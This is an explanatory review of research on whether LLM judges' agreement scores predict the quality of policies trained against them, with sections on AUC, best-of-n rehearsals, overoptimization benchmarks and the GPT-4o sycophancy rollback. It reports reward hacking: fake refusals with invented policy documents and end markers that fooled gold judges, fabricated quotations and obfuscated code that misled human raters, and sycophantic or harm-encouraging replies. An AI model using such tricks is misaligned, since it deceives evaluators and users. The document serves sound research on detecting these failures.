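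Under the exp(score/b) rule from the worked example, relaxing the KL penalty raises 1/b, and the average score rises with 1/b at a rate equal to the variance of the scores. Suppose half of a policy's responses are good, and a judge gives every good response 0.51 and every bad one 0.49. The judge ranks every pair correctly, and with a pass mark of 0.5 it agrees with humans 100% of the time. To raise the share of good responses to 90%, the developer needs b = 0.009. If the judge gave good responses 1 and bad ones 0, b = 0.45 would produce the same policy, so the narrower gap between scores requires a 1/b fifty times as large.

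GRPO partly corrects for small score gaps by rescaling each group's scores, so a gap of 0.02 counts as much as a gap of 1. Rescaling can't help when every score is the same, so a perfect pass-or-fail judge is useless on a group of eight responses if all are right or all are wrong. If each response has a 50% chance of being right, this happens to fewer than 1% of groups. At 90%, it happens to 43%, so even with a perfect judge, the policy learns from fewer groups as it improves.

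*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested whether a more accurate judge produces a better trained model. Its judges checked responses against rubrics, either marking each criterion true or false or rating from 0 to 10 how well the response met it. The researchers used GRPO to train two small Qwen policies on medical and science questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on four benchmarks. To measure the judges' accuracy, the researchers compared their verdicts on responses from training with a majority vote of three stronger models.

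For both judges, the more accurate reward format usually produced the worse policy. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but produced the better policy in seven of eight benchmark comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B, ratings were more accurate in three of the four settings, but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. Ratings also produced fewer tied rewards than verdicts in all eight combinations of judge, policy and subject.

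But this evidence is thin. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings raised the benchmark score by about 1 point out of 100 on average, often no more than the variation between repeated runs. Across both judges, ratings led to the higher score in 10 of 16 comparisons, and a result at least that good would occur by chance 23% of the time. Each trained policy also appears in two comparisons, so the results are not independent.

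A second experiment in the same paper supports using a judge's accuracy to predict how good the trained policy will be. The researchers varied whether the judge wrote a critique before its verdict, after it or not at all. Judges that gave the verdict first and then a critique were the most accurate in five of eight settings. Their policies had the highest average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the weaker judge but only four of eight with the stronger one. Compared with the usual order, putting the verdict first also made the judges accept more of the criteria that the majority vote rejected. The few extra false positives did no visible damage in these runs, perhaps because the policies never learned to seek them out.

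A reward can fail by being flat or by being exploitable. A flat reward wastes computing time and leaves the policy roughly where it started, so it is safe in a weak sense. An exploitable reward has plenty of variance, but some of it leads the policy towards responses that humans reject. Less accurate formats that train better policies are good evidence that agreement scores don't detect flat rewards, but they are little evidence about exploitation. More variance doesn't prevent exploitation either. To make their rewards finer-grained, Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, and their policies still exploited several of the judges.

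### How well a judge separates right from wrong at the start

The strongest evidence that a judge's starting quality matters comes from Wang's experiments with two small Qwen policies on grade-school mathematics. The trained policies fooled judges less if the judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. Wang measured this ability as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1.

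Wang measured how much training fooled each judge by dividing the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by the largest rise possible. Judges with a higher starting AUC tended to be fooled less. The rank correlation across the 12 pairings of judge and policy was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Pooling the two policies weakened the correlation, because the same judge had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, which were harder to judge, but training with that policy didn't fool it more. Among the seven judges paired with the smaller policy, the correlation was −0.89.

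Wang's published figures also show each policy's accuracy after training. The smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved 33% of 200 held-out problems before training.

| Judge | Starting AUC | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 89% | 21% |
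| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 99% | 9% |

The seven judges rank almost identically by starting AUC and by the policy's final accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. For the five judges paired with the larger policy, the two rankings match exactly. For either policy, a developer who chose the judge with the highest starting AUC would have picked the one that did the least damage. With 200 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, and each pairing had only two to four runs, so the order of judges with similar accuracies is unreliable, but the drop from 33% to single digits under the weakest judges is far too large to be noise.

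AUC predicted harm in this experiment, but it couldn't have predicted benefit, because there was almost none. No pairing raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any checkpoint. The larger policy gained about 5 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6) when the answer key supplied the reward, so a better reward could have produced an improvement that it didn't get from the judges. The recipe may not have improved the smaller policy under any reward.

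Measured improvement also depends on how the model generates its answers. Wang's accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with its most probable token. When the policies sampled their answers at random, as they do during training, accuracy rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy was 23 points above its starting level by step 50, while its greedy accuracy had hardly moved. Wang explains the rise as sharpening, in which the policy's samples concentrate on the answer it already considered most likely. Training with the answer key had the same effect. Sampled accuracy alone, over the first 50 steps, would therefore make a mediocre judge appear to have greatly improved the policy.

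A judge's starting AUC is a weaker predictor of when the hacking begins. Its correlation with the step at which a judge was first substantially fooled was 0.51, with an interval that includes zero. Another possible predictor is the gap in ability between judge and policy, since some researchers argue that hacking is worst when the judge is the weaker of the two. Wang specified two comparisons in advance to test this. In each, the judge should have taken at least as long to be fooled in the pairing where it had the larger advantage over the policy, but it was fooled sooner, in one comparison 3.5 times sooner. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the case of a weaker judge, which worries people most, remains almost untested.

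Wang also tried to improve on AUC. He screened eight other measures computable before training and chose how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises with the judge's score. On the pairings used for screening, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with how deeply training fooled the judge, against 0.76 for AUC. He then fixed the choice and tested both measures on three new judges, without looking at results until the runs had finished. AUC put all three judges in the right order, while the new measure got one pair wrong and had about twice the average error. Three judges are too few to settle which measure is better, and a random ordering would be right one time in six. But the reversal is a reason for caution, because a measure's results on the data used to choose it can overstate how well it predicts new cases.

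AUC's main weakness as a predictor is in comparing judges from different developers. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B started with nearly the same AUC and accepted nearly the same share of wrong answers, but after training, OLMo had clearly been fooled more. Within each family, the larger judge always held up better. Wang also notes that Huang and colleagues (2026) found that more accurate mathematics verifiers were still hacked, especially after fine-tuning, so he limits his own result to judges used as released. The way a developer makes a judge may matter as much as the judge's score.

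### Nearly equal agreement, opposite results

Liu and colleagues varied the agreement score. They treated one strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold" judge whose scores counted as the truth. This avoids noisy human labels, because the same judge supplies the training labels, the agreement figures and the final assessment.

The gold judge scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges learned by distillation, imitating the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. A round of GRPO followed, which rewarded scores close to the gold judge's and mainly reduced malformed output.

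The researchers measured each small judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. They then used the small judges' scores as rewards to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) using GRPO with no KL penalty for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then scored each policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
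|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning, very short reasoning | 79.9 | hacking, more severe than with medium reasoning |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | scores rise to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium reasoning | 86.0 | mixed, best for Qwen2.5-7B |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | rise, then collapse |
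| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | scores rise to a high level |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | hacking |

No cut-off on the agreement score separates the successes from the failures. A developer choosing by agreement alone would have picked the judge with the highest agreement, which led to hacking. A judge nearly four points lower, with less than a third of the parameters, led to high gold scores. The rubric-aided judge had even received criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt.

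Agreement predicted policy quality better among judges built in the same way. When the researchers distilled 8B judges from short, medium and long reasoning, agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and the policies improved in the same order. Policies trained with larger non-reasoning judges also peaked higher and collapsed later. This resembles Wang's finding that starting quality ranked judges well within a model family but less well between families. Agreement also predicted the results for judges that compared two responses instead of scoring one. The reasoning version agreed with the gold judge on the winner 94.8% of the time and produced a policy that the gold judge scored highly, while the non-reasoning version agreed 90.0% of the time and led to hacking.

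Liu and colleagues tried the usual remedy, a KL penalty, with the 14B non-reasoning judge, but the policy exploited the judge at all four weights they tested, from 0.001 to 0.1. A judge with much lower agreement could be less dangerous. When the researchers trained policies against Qwen3-4B as released, without teaching it to imitate the gold judge, the policies improved only slightly by the gold judge's standard, but they did not collapse.

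The agreement scores don't make clear why judges with similar scores led to such different results. The validation examples came from a range of other models, and the trained policies ended up writing very different responses. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to produce high gold scores. The responses the policies learned to write suggest a less flattering reason for those high scores.

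### Refusals that the gold judge rewarded

With the distilled reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then climbed much faster. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy they had trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and every one followed the same formula. In one example, the user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The model replied that platform rules forbade it to write any text. It then printed a marker for the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct and well explained, and an invented policy document that prohibited essays, personal development plans and answers about habits.

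The policy did not exist, but the gold judge accepted the fabricated rules as the ones it should apply. It noted that the request violated them and gave the refusal a 9, the highest score. Its prompt had told it to treat responses crafted to win high scores as very poor, but its written reasoning concluded that "There's no adversarial content." The researchers then rewrote the prompt several times, including with rules aimed at this trick, and the gold judge still failed to catch it.

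The policy therefore succeeded by the study's own measure even though its output was useless to an ordinary reader, which changes how to interpret the table above. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges developed flaws that the gold judge could detect, so its scores fell. Policies trained with the distilled judges seem to have exploited a weakness that the gold judge shared. One plausible reason is that a judge that learns to reason like its teacher also inherits the teacher's weaknesses. Policies that exploited judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning did not fool the gold judge, which supports this explanation, but Liu and colleagues did not test it directly.

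Measuring agreement again during training would not have helped if the training judge had been compared with the gold judge. By the end, both judges gave the refusals close to full marks, so their agreement would have looked excellent.

The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer. On the benchmark's 250 creative-writing prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. That placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models available. On the benchmark's 500 harder prompts, many of them on programming and mathematics, it scored only 39% against a different baseline. The other two base models did not reach similar results with this kind of judge.

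A Llama policy that the researchers trained with the pairwise reasoning judge did better still, scoring 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts, level with o3. Its outputs contained fake end-of-file markers, repeated praise of its own answer, and invented requirements attached to the user's request, which the policy's answer met and the baseline's did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. In 2025 many developers would have accepted GPT-4.1 or gpt-oss-120b as an independent check, though both are now dated and current models may resist these particular tricks.

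These refusals matter for the other evidence about predictive validity because most of it also relies on stand-ins for human judgment. GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the refusal a 9, also graded the trained policies in the comparison of rating formats. The risk is smaller there because it checked detailed criteria one at a time, and a refusal to discuss a patient's symptoms would meet few of them. But the differences it measured were only about a point, and a modest shared bias could produce them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the shared base model probably makes accuracy look like a better predictor than it would if people graded the policies. Persuasive writing can't change a score from Wang's answer key, but keys exist only for questions whose answers a program can check, and developers mostly use judges when there is no key.

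## What human raters find in models trained on AI feedback

Apart from the public votes behind Preference Proxy Evaluations, most of the evidence so far comes from a stronger model or an answer key instead of human raters, mainly because of cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that comparing two summaries cost about $0.67 with a human rater and $0.06 with GPT-4, at the prices of the time. A single model also applies one standard throughout, which is why Liu and colleagues used one gold judge.

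An experiment of this kind measures how highly one model scores a policy optimized for another. It can't show whether people would notice the same rise or fall in quality, and the model standing in for them can be too lenient or too harsh. The gold judge gave top scores to refusals that no reader would want, while the panel that graded medical answers without a rubric may have scored long answers lower than a doctor would.

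### Where AI feedback did as well as human feedback

The strongest case for trusting agreement comes from Google, where Lee and colleagues trained a small model, PaLM 2 XS, to summarize Reddit posts, hold helpful conversations and hold harmless ones. For each task, one policy learned from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) and another from the preferences of a larger model, PaLM 2 L (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). In both cases, a reward model first learned to predict the preferences, and the policy then trained on its scores. Human raters judged about 6,000 responses, with three raters for each.

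| Task | AI labeller's agreement with humans | Policy trained on AI labels | Policy trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | beat the starting policy 71% of the time | 73% |
| Helpful conversation | 69.1% | beat the starting policy 63% of the time | 64% |
| Harmless conversation | 72.1% | 88% of responses harmless | 76% |

Human raters preferred the AI-trained and human-trained policies about equally often in direct comparisons, choosing the AI-trained one 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful conversation. On harmlessness, the AI-trained policy clearly did better than the human-trained one, and both improved on the starting policy's 64% harmless rate. By the human ratings, all three AI-trained policies were safe, although the AI labeller disagreed with human preferences on between a fifth and a third of the comparisons.

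Some of the gain on summaries came from length. The trained policies' summaries averaged about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting policy, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. Lee and colleagues estimated that at equal length, the trained policies' win rates against the starting policy would fall from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. They would still win more often than not, but their lead over 50% would shrink by more than half. The correction made little difference for helpful conversation.

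Lee and colleagues measured the labeller only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. Those pairs are probably easier, so the labeller's 78% agreement with humans on summaries may not be directly comparable with the 73–77% at which humans agreed with one another on the same dataset.

Agreement also explains less of the success than it seems to. In a further experiment, PaLM 2 XS itself did the labelling. It agreed with humans on only 62.7% of summary pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and when the researchers swapped the two summaries, it chose the same position 56% of the time. The policy trained on its labels still beat the starting policy 68% of the time. When the researchers skipped the reward model and had PaLM 2 XS score each summary from 1 to 10 during training, the win rate rose to 74%, or 65% at equal length. This direct version is the closest of their experiments to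 training against a judge, and it used the labeller with the lowest agreement. The 62.7% figure comes from comparing pairs, so the 1-to-10 scores could agree with humans more or less often. Errors from favouring a position may also be closer to random noise than to a consistent preference for bad summaries, and random noise mostly just slows training.

Lee and colleagues also trained two summary policies that differed only in the prompt given to the AI labeller. Labels from the first prompt agreed with humans 76.1% of the time, and labels from the second 78.0%. Raters preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length, so the labels with higher agreement produced the better policy. But the reward model trained on the second set of labels matched held-out human preferences only 74.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the first. A developer who had validated the reward models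 instead of the labels would have chosen the worse policy. The researchers concluded that finding out whether a reward model is useful requires training a policy on it and having people rate the result.

### How hard those runs optimized

Training used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, against 0.95 for the reward. This setting isn't comparable to the penalty of about the same size that ruined the policy in the worked example, because a penalty's strength depends on the scale of the reward. The run went through the data eight times, so it wasn't especially short. For the summary policy, that means roughly 7,300 updates if each batch of 128 posts produced one.

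Lee and colleagues' method of choosing the final policy probably helped keep it safe. They took four high-reward checkpoints from each run, had another language model compare each one's responses with the starting policy's, read about a dozen responses themselves, and picked the checkpoint that did best on both checks. Their result shows that a run on AI feedback can produce a policy people like at some point, and that a modest check can find it, but not that people would have liked the policy with the highest reward.

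Policies trained on human feedback and those trained on AI feedback both often ended their summaries with stray full stops or spaces, a small sign of reward hacking. Lee and colleagues suspected that the reward models scored these endings higher, and removed them automatically before raters saw the summaries. They also tried a fourth dataset of human preferences, but neither kind of feedback produced a meaningful improvement there after the correction for length.

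### A small human check from 2026

The models in this experiment are long obsolete, but people still cite it as the main evidence. The 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* cites it for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue, and adds that AI feedback inherits many of the problems of human feedback.

Few recent studies seem to check a judge-based reward before training, train on it and then have people rate the result. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is one that does. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt in advance. During training, a Qwen3.5 judge marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and separately scored the whole response out of 10. Short programs checked explicit requirements such as word counts, and the reward averaged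 the three results. Before training, this reward scored 85.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with 80.0 for the judge alone. The researchers then trained four policies for about 800 steps each, and all four improved on all five benchmarks.

Three human annotators also evaluated one policy, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on 150 prompts, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the trained policy won 76 comparisons, lost 13 and tied 61. Four language-model judges, also voting by majority, gave it 95 wins, 20 losses and 35 ties.

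The trained policy won more often with the model judges than with the human raters, mainly because the humans called more ties. Among pairs with a clear winner, it won 85% of the time with the humans and 83% with the models. In this small sample, the model judges therefore favored the same policy as the humans.

This is evidence that training on a validated judge produced a policy people preferred, but the evidence is limited and comes from an easy case. The annotators were unpaid non-experts recruited internally, and Weng and colleagues describe the exercise as a diagnostic check. The policy they rated was weak and had much room to improve, scoring 2.7 on Arena-Hard before training and 4.1 after. The largest gain on that benchmark, 19.5 points, came from a different policy that the annotators didn't rate. Because the annotators compared policies and did not grade the reward, the check can't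 show whether the judge still agreed with people about individual responses by the end of training.

### Approval without correctness

In these studies, the human raters' preferences counted as the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who compared ten reward models.) They chose two tasks with known answers so they could measure human approval separately from correctness.

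In the first task, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The correct answer came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the second task, the policy wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average). The policies were versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters.

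For the question task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preference votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit. For programs, they observed that their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators themselves, which made it almost as good as another human by the usual validation standard.

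After the models were trained, 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering judged answers to the questions and had three minutes for each answer. Ten computer science and engineering students judged programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers paid them more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
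|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three runs, correctness barely changed, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the result. In the second run, the evaluators' errors rose much more than their approval. If accuracy stayed flat, they also rejected about 5 more correct answers per 100 responses.

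The trained policies had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented plausible quotations and statistics, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. Their wrong programs often passed all of the student evaluators' own tests, which the policy had never seen. These programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to check by reading. The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the starting policy's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain why they missed the errors.

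Error rates rose for 71–76% of the people judging answers to questions and for 90% of the students, so the effect wasn't due to a few gullible evaluators either. With only ten students, the programming result is barely significant (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues had also started with a different set of questions and reweighted the data to get the published figures. The policies were small and errors in the tasks were hard to spot in a few minutes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models or to tasks like short summaries.

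### Quick verdicts and careful ones

In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated more strongly with the two simplest tests (0.59) than with the full set of tests that defined correctness (0.49). A developer who picked a reward by its agreement with these evaluators would have rejected the accurate one. Yet when the researchers trained on true correctness, the policies became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

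Agreement with human verdicts is therefore only as good a target as the verdicts themselves. A judge can match hurried raters closely because it takes the same shortcuts, such as trusting a confident tone or a quotation that nobody has looked up. A more careful judge will then agree with the raters less often and seem worse. Comparing judges with people who had time to check the answers would correct the ranking, but it costs more. The people who produced the answer key for the question task had no time limit.

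Careful labels don't solve the whole problem. The second reward model learned from people who had judged arguments without a time limit, yet training on it still raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41% to 65%. Those people had judged arguments written by humans and GPT-4, so their labels, like any validation sample, didn't cover the new arguments that the trained policy would write.

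What it means for a run to be safe in the weak sense also depends on who the raters are. All three of Wen and colleagues' runs pass easily with hurried raters, and they also pass with careful ones, since correctness didn't fall. But a person who relied on the trained model would have been wrong more often than before, and neither average shows this. To detect it, a developer has to track how often people accept wrong answers, separately from their overall approval rate.

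Even a careful reader can approve of a response that later harms them. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* tested this with simulated users, training 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters against a judge that predicted how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users wanted short-sighted reassurance, like someone looking for an excuse to drink. The paper's example of the failure it was looking for is a reply that encourages a 23-year-old to take up smoking to stay thin.

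A second judge then scored how far each trained model encouraged harmful choices or echoed the user's politics. When the models played a therapist, larger ones exploited the short-sighted users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. When they acted as general assistants, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics. In the therapist setting, many of the larger models found kind, safe replies that also earned high satisfaction scores, so the same reward didn't always lead to harm. The users were simulated, and people only checked the second judge's harm scores. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common on a marketplace benchmark.

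### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

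The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

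Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed datasets, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the positive results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

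By Sunday, April 27, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The suspect signal was feedback from human users, so the episode doesn't test whether a language-model judge is safe to train on. It is still relevant to offline validation in general. OpenAI had more data than almost any developer could collect, including live tests with real users, and still missed a change that became obvious within two days of wide use. The A/B test measured whether people liked the responses and found that they did.

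## How to test a judge before and during training

OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B test showed how the new model did on measures the company already tracked. A developer training against a judge can run a narrower test of how well the judge agrees with people on the responses that this training will produce.

Let πₛ be the policy that results from optimizing against the judge with strength s, where s is a KL divergence or the n in best-of-n. Let A(πₛ) be the judge's agreement with humans on responses from πₛ. The judge's reliability under optimization is A(πₛ) measured over a range of values of s. The usual validation score measures agreement only before optimization, where the KL divergence is 0 or n is 1. For the judge in the worked example, A(πₛ) falls from 98% to 31% as s increases. For the judge that wrongly rejected some good responses, it also starts at 98% but rises towards 100%,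 because the policy stops writing the responses that judge wrongly rejects.

The curve depends on the policy, the prompts and the optimization method as well as the judge, so a developer can't take it from someone else's experiment. The developer also needs the average human rating at each s, which determines whether a run is safe in the sense used here, because agreement can fall while responses get better, as it did in the worked example up to 0.59 nats.

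### A rehearsal with best-of-n

Best-of-n selection gives a cheap estimate of the first part of the curve, before any training:

1. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy, and have the judge score them all.
2. For n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, keep the response that the judge scores highest among the first n.
3. Have people rate only these winners, without telling them which n each one came from.
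4. Plot the judge's average score and the human average against n.

If both lines rise, the judge is still picking out better responses. If the judge's line rises while the human line flattens, further optimization is wasted. If the human line drops below its value at n = 1, the judge is unsafe at that optimization strength.

The number of labels needed depends on how big a change the developer wants to detect. Suppose people disagree with the judge on 5% of responses at n = 1 and on 20% of the winners at some higher n, which must be at least 4 because selection multiplies the rate by at most n. With 76 labels at each point, the developer would expect about 4 disagreements at the first and 15 at the second. A standard test at the 5% significance level would detect that rise 80% of the time. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% equally often takes about 435 labels per point.

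People need to label few responses because the same response often wins at more than one value of n. The judge's top pick from 16 responses is also its top pick from the first 4 a quarter of the time, so covering all four values of n takes an average of 3.25 labels per prompt. For 76 prompts, people label about 250 responses, while the judge scores 4,864.

Best-of-n selection has given mixed results as a rehearsal for training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, two judges picked the best of several answers, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the winners. The winners beat a single random answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points at n = 4 and 17.2 points at n = 40, so these judges were still useful at about 2.7 nats. One of the judges was a smaller model from the same family as the grader, which could have inflated its results. In *More Convincing, Not More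 Correct*, by contrast, best-of-n selection alone on programming and competition mathematics reproduced the wrong but convincing answers that training had produced elsewhere.

In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, judges were less accurate at picking one verified answer from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with a single alternative. Some of that drop comes simply from adding alternatives, since a judge that is right in 90% of independent one-to-one comparisons would pick the correct answer over five alternatives only 59% of the time. But a judge used as a reward signal has to do the harder task, so its accuracy on pairs overstates how well it would do in that role.

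A rehearsal can miss flaws that the starting policy almost never triggers. About once in 9,200 attempts, the base model that Lyu and colleagues used wrote an empty response of a kind that judges sometimes accept. At that rate, a rehearsal with 4,864 responses would have only about a 41% chance of including one, but a long training run might still find and exploit the flaw. Best-of-64 sampling also reaches a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats from the starting policy, and reinforcement learning usually goes much further. So a judge that fails the rehearsal is probably unfit for training, but a pass is evidence only that the judge holds up under light optimization.

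### Benchmarks built on overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turned the rehearsal into a metric. (Their title resembles that of Wen and colleagues, but the teams are different.) They used 14 open reward models and two policies on 500 mathematics problems, where an answer key replaces the human raters. For each problem, the policy wrote 1,024 answers, and each reward model picked its favourite from groups of increasing size. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues to the results and defined the degree of overoptimization, γ, as

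γ = (area between the curve for the true reward and the curve for the reward model) ÷ (area under the curve for the true reward).

A γ of 0 means that choosing with the reward model works as well as choosing with the truth.

γ predicted how well policies did after PPO training, with an r² above 0.7, meaning that it accounted for more than 70% of the variation between reward models. It also predicted the results of best-of-64 selection, which is less surprising, since both come from the same procedure. The PPO result is the best evidence that a rehearsal predicts training. But measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model calls per reward model, and without an answer key somebody would have to label the winners.

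Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a small fixed test that predicts γ. They compared 16 designs, which differ in where the correct and incorrect solutions come from and how many the reward model ranks. Five of the designs show the range.

| Test design | r² with γ, mathematics policy | r² with γ, general policy |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution against one from a raw GPT-4 (RewardBench's design) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
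| Three restyled versions of one correct solution against three of one wrong solution | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One machine-written correct solution against one wrong solution from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One machine-written correct solution against nine wrong ones from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three correct against three wrong solutions, all from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

In the last two rows, a reward model passes a problem only if it scores the correct solutions above all the wrong ones. The first design predicts almost nothing, probably because a reward model can tell the solutions apart without checking the mathematics. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of the machine-written ones, and raw GPT-4's solutions tended to be rambling. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also found that RewardBench scores correlated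 only weakly with the quality of optimized policies, while scores on a one-against-many benchmark correlated strongly.

The practical advice for developers is to validate a judge on several responses per prompt, from varied models, that differ in quality but are similar in length and style. This takes few resources and removes some judges that would fail in training. However, it doesn't show when a given run will go wrong, and the test design that best predicts γ may not best predict training results. One design had an r² of about 0.9 against γ but only 0.74 against the PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83 against the PPO results. For this reason, Kim and colleagues warn against tuning a benchmark to match γ. On safety prompts, their design's r² was not statistically significant, but the design still ranked nine reward models roughly correctly (a rank correlation above 0.6).

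A small trial run can expose problems that a benchmark misses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared a reward model from Skywork with a prompted judge, Qwen3-235B. The Skywork model scored higher on RewardBench 2, but in early experiments its scores made the fine-tuned models much worse, so the paper uses the judge.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

A developer can also alter a response in a way that shouldn't matter and see whether the judge's score changes. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, built a detector on this idea. For each response, it makes five copies with a different layout, for instance with bullet points instead of paragraphs, and five copies with the layout kept but the content reworded or condensed. It then computes

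G = Δ_format ÷ (Δ_format + Δ_content),

where each Δ is the average drop in the judge's score over one set of copies. A G above 0.6 suggests that the response owes its score mostly to its layout. Automatic checks discard copies whose meaning has changed too much.

The full system adds two more detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the other flags answers that improve while the reasoning behind them gets worse. Akter and colleagues tested the system on four tasks, including summaries and safety refusals, with Llama 3 policies and with GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge. People labelled 1,200 responses.

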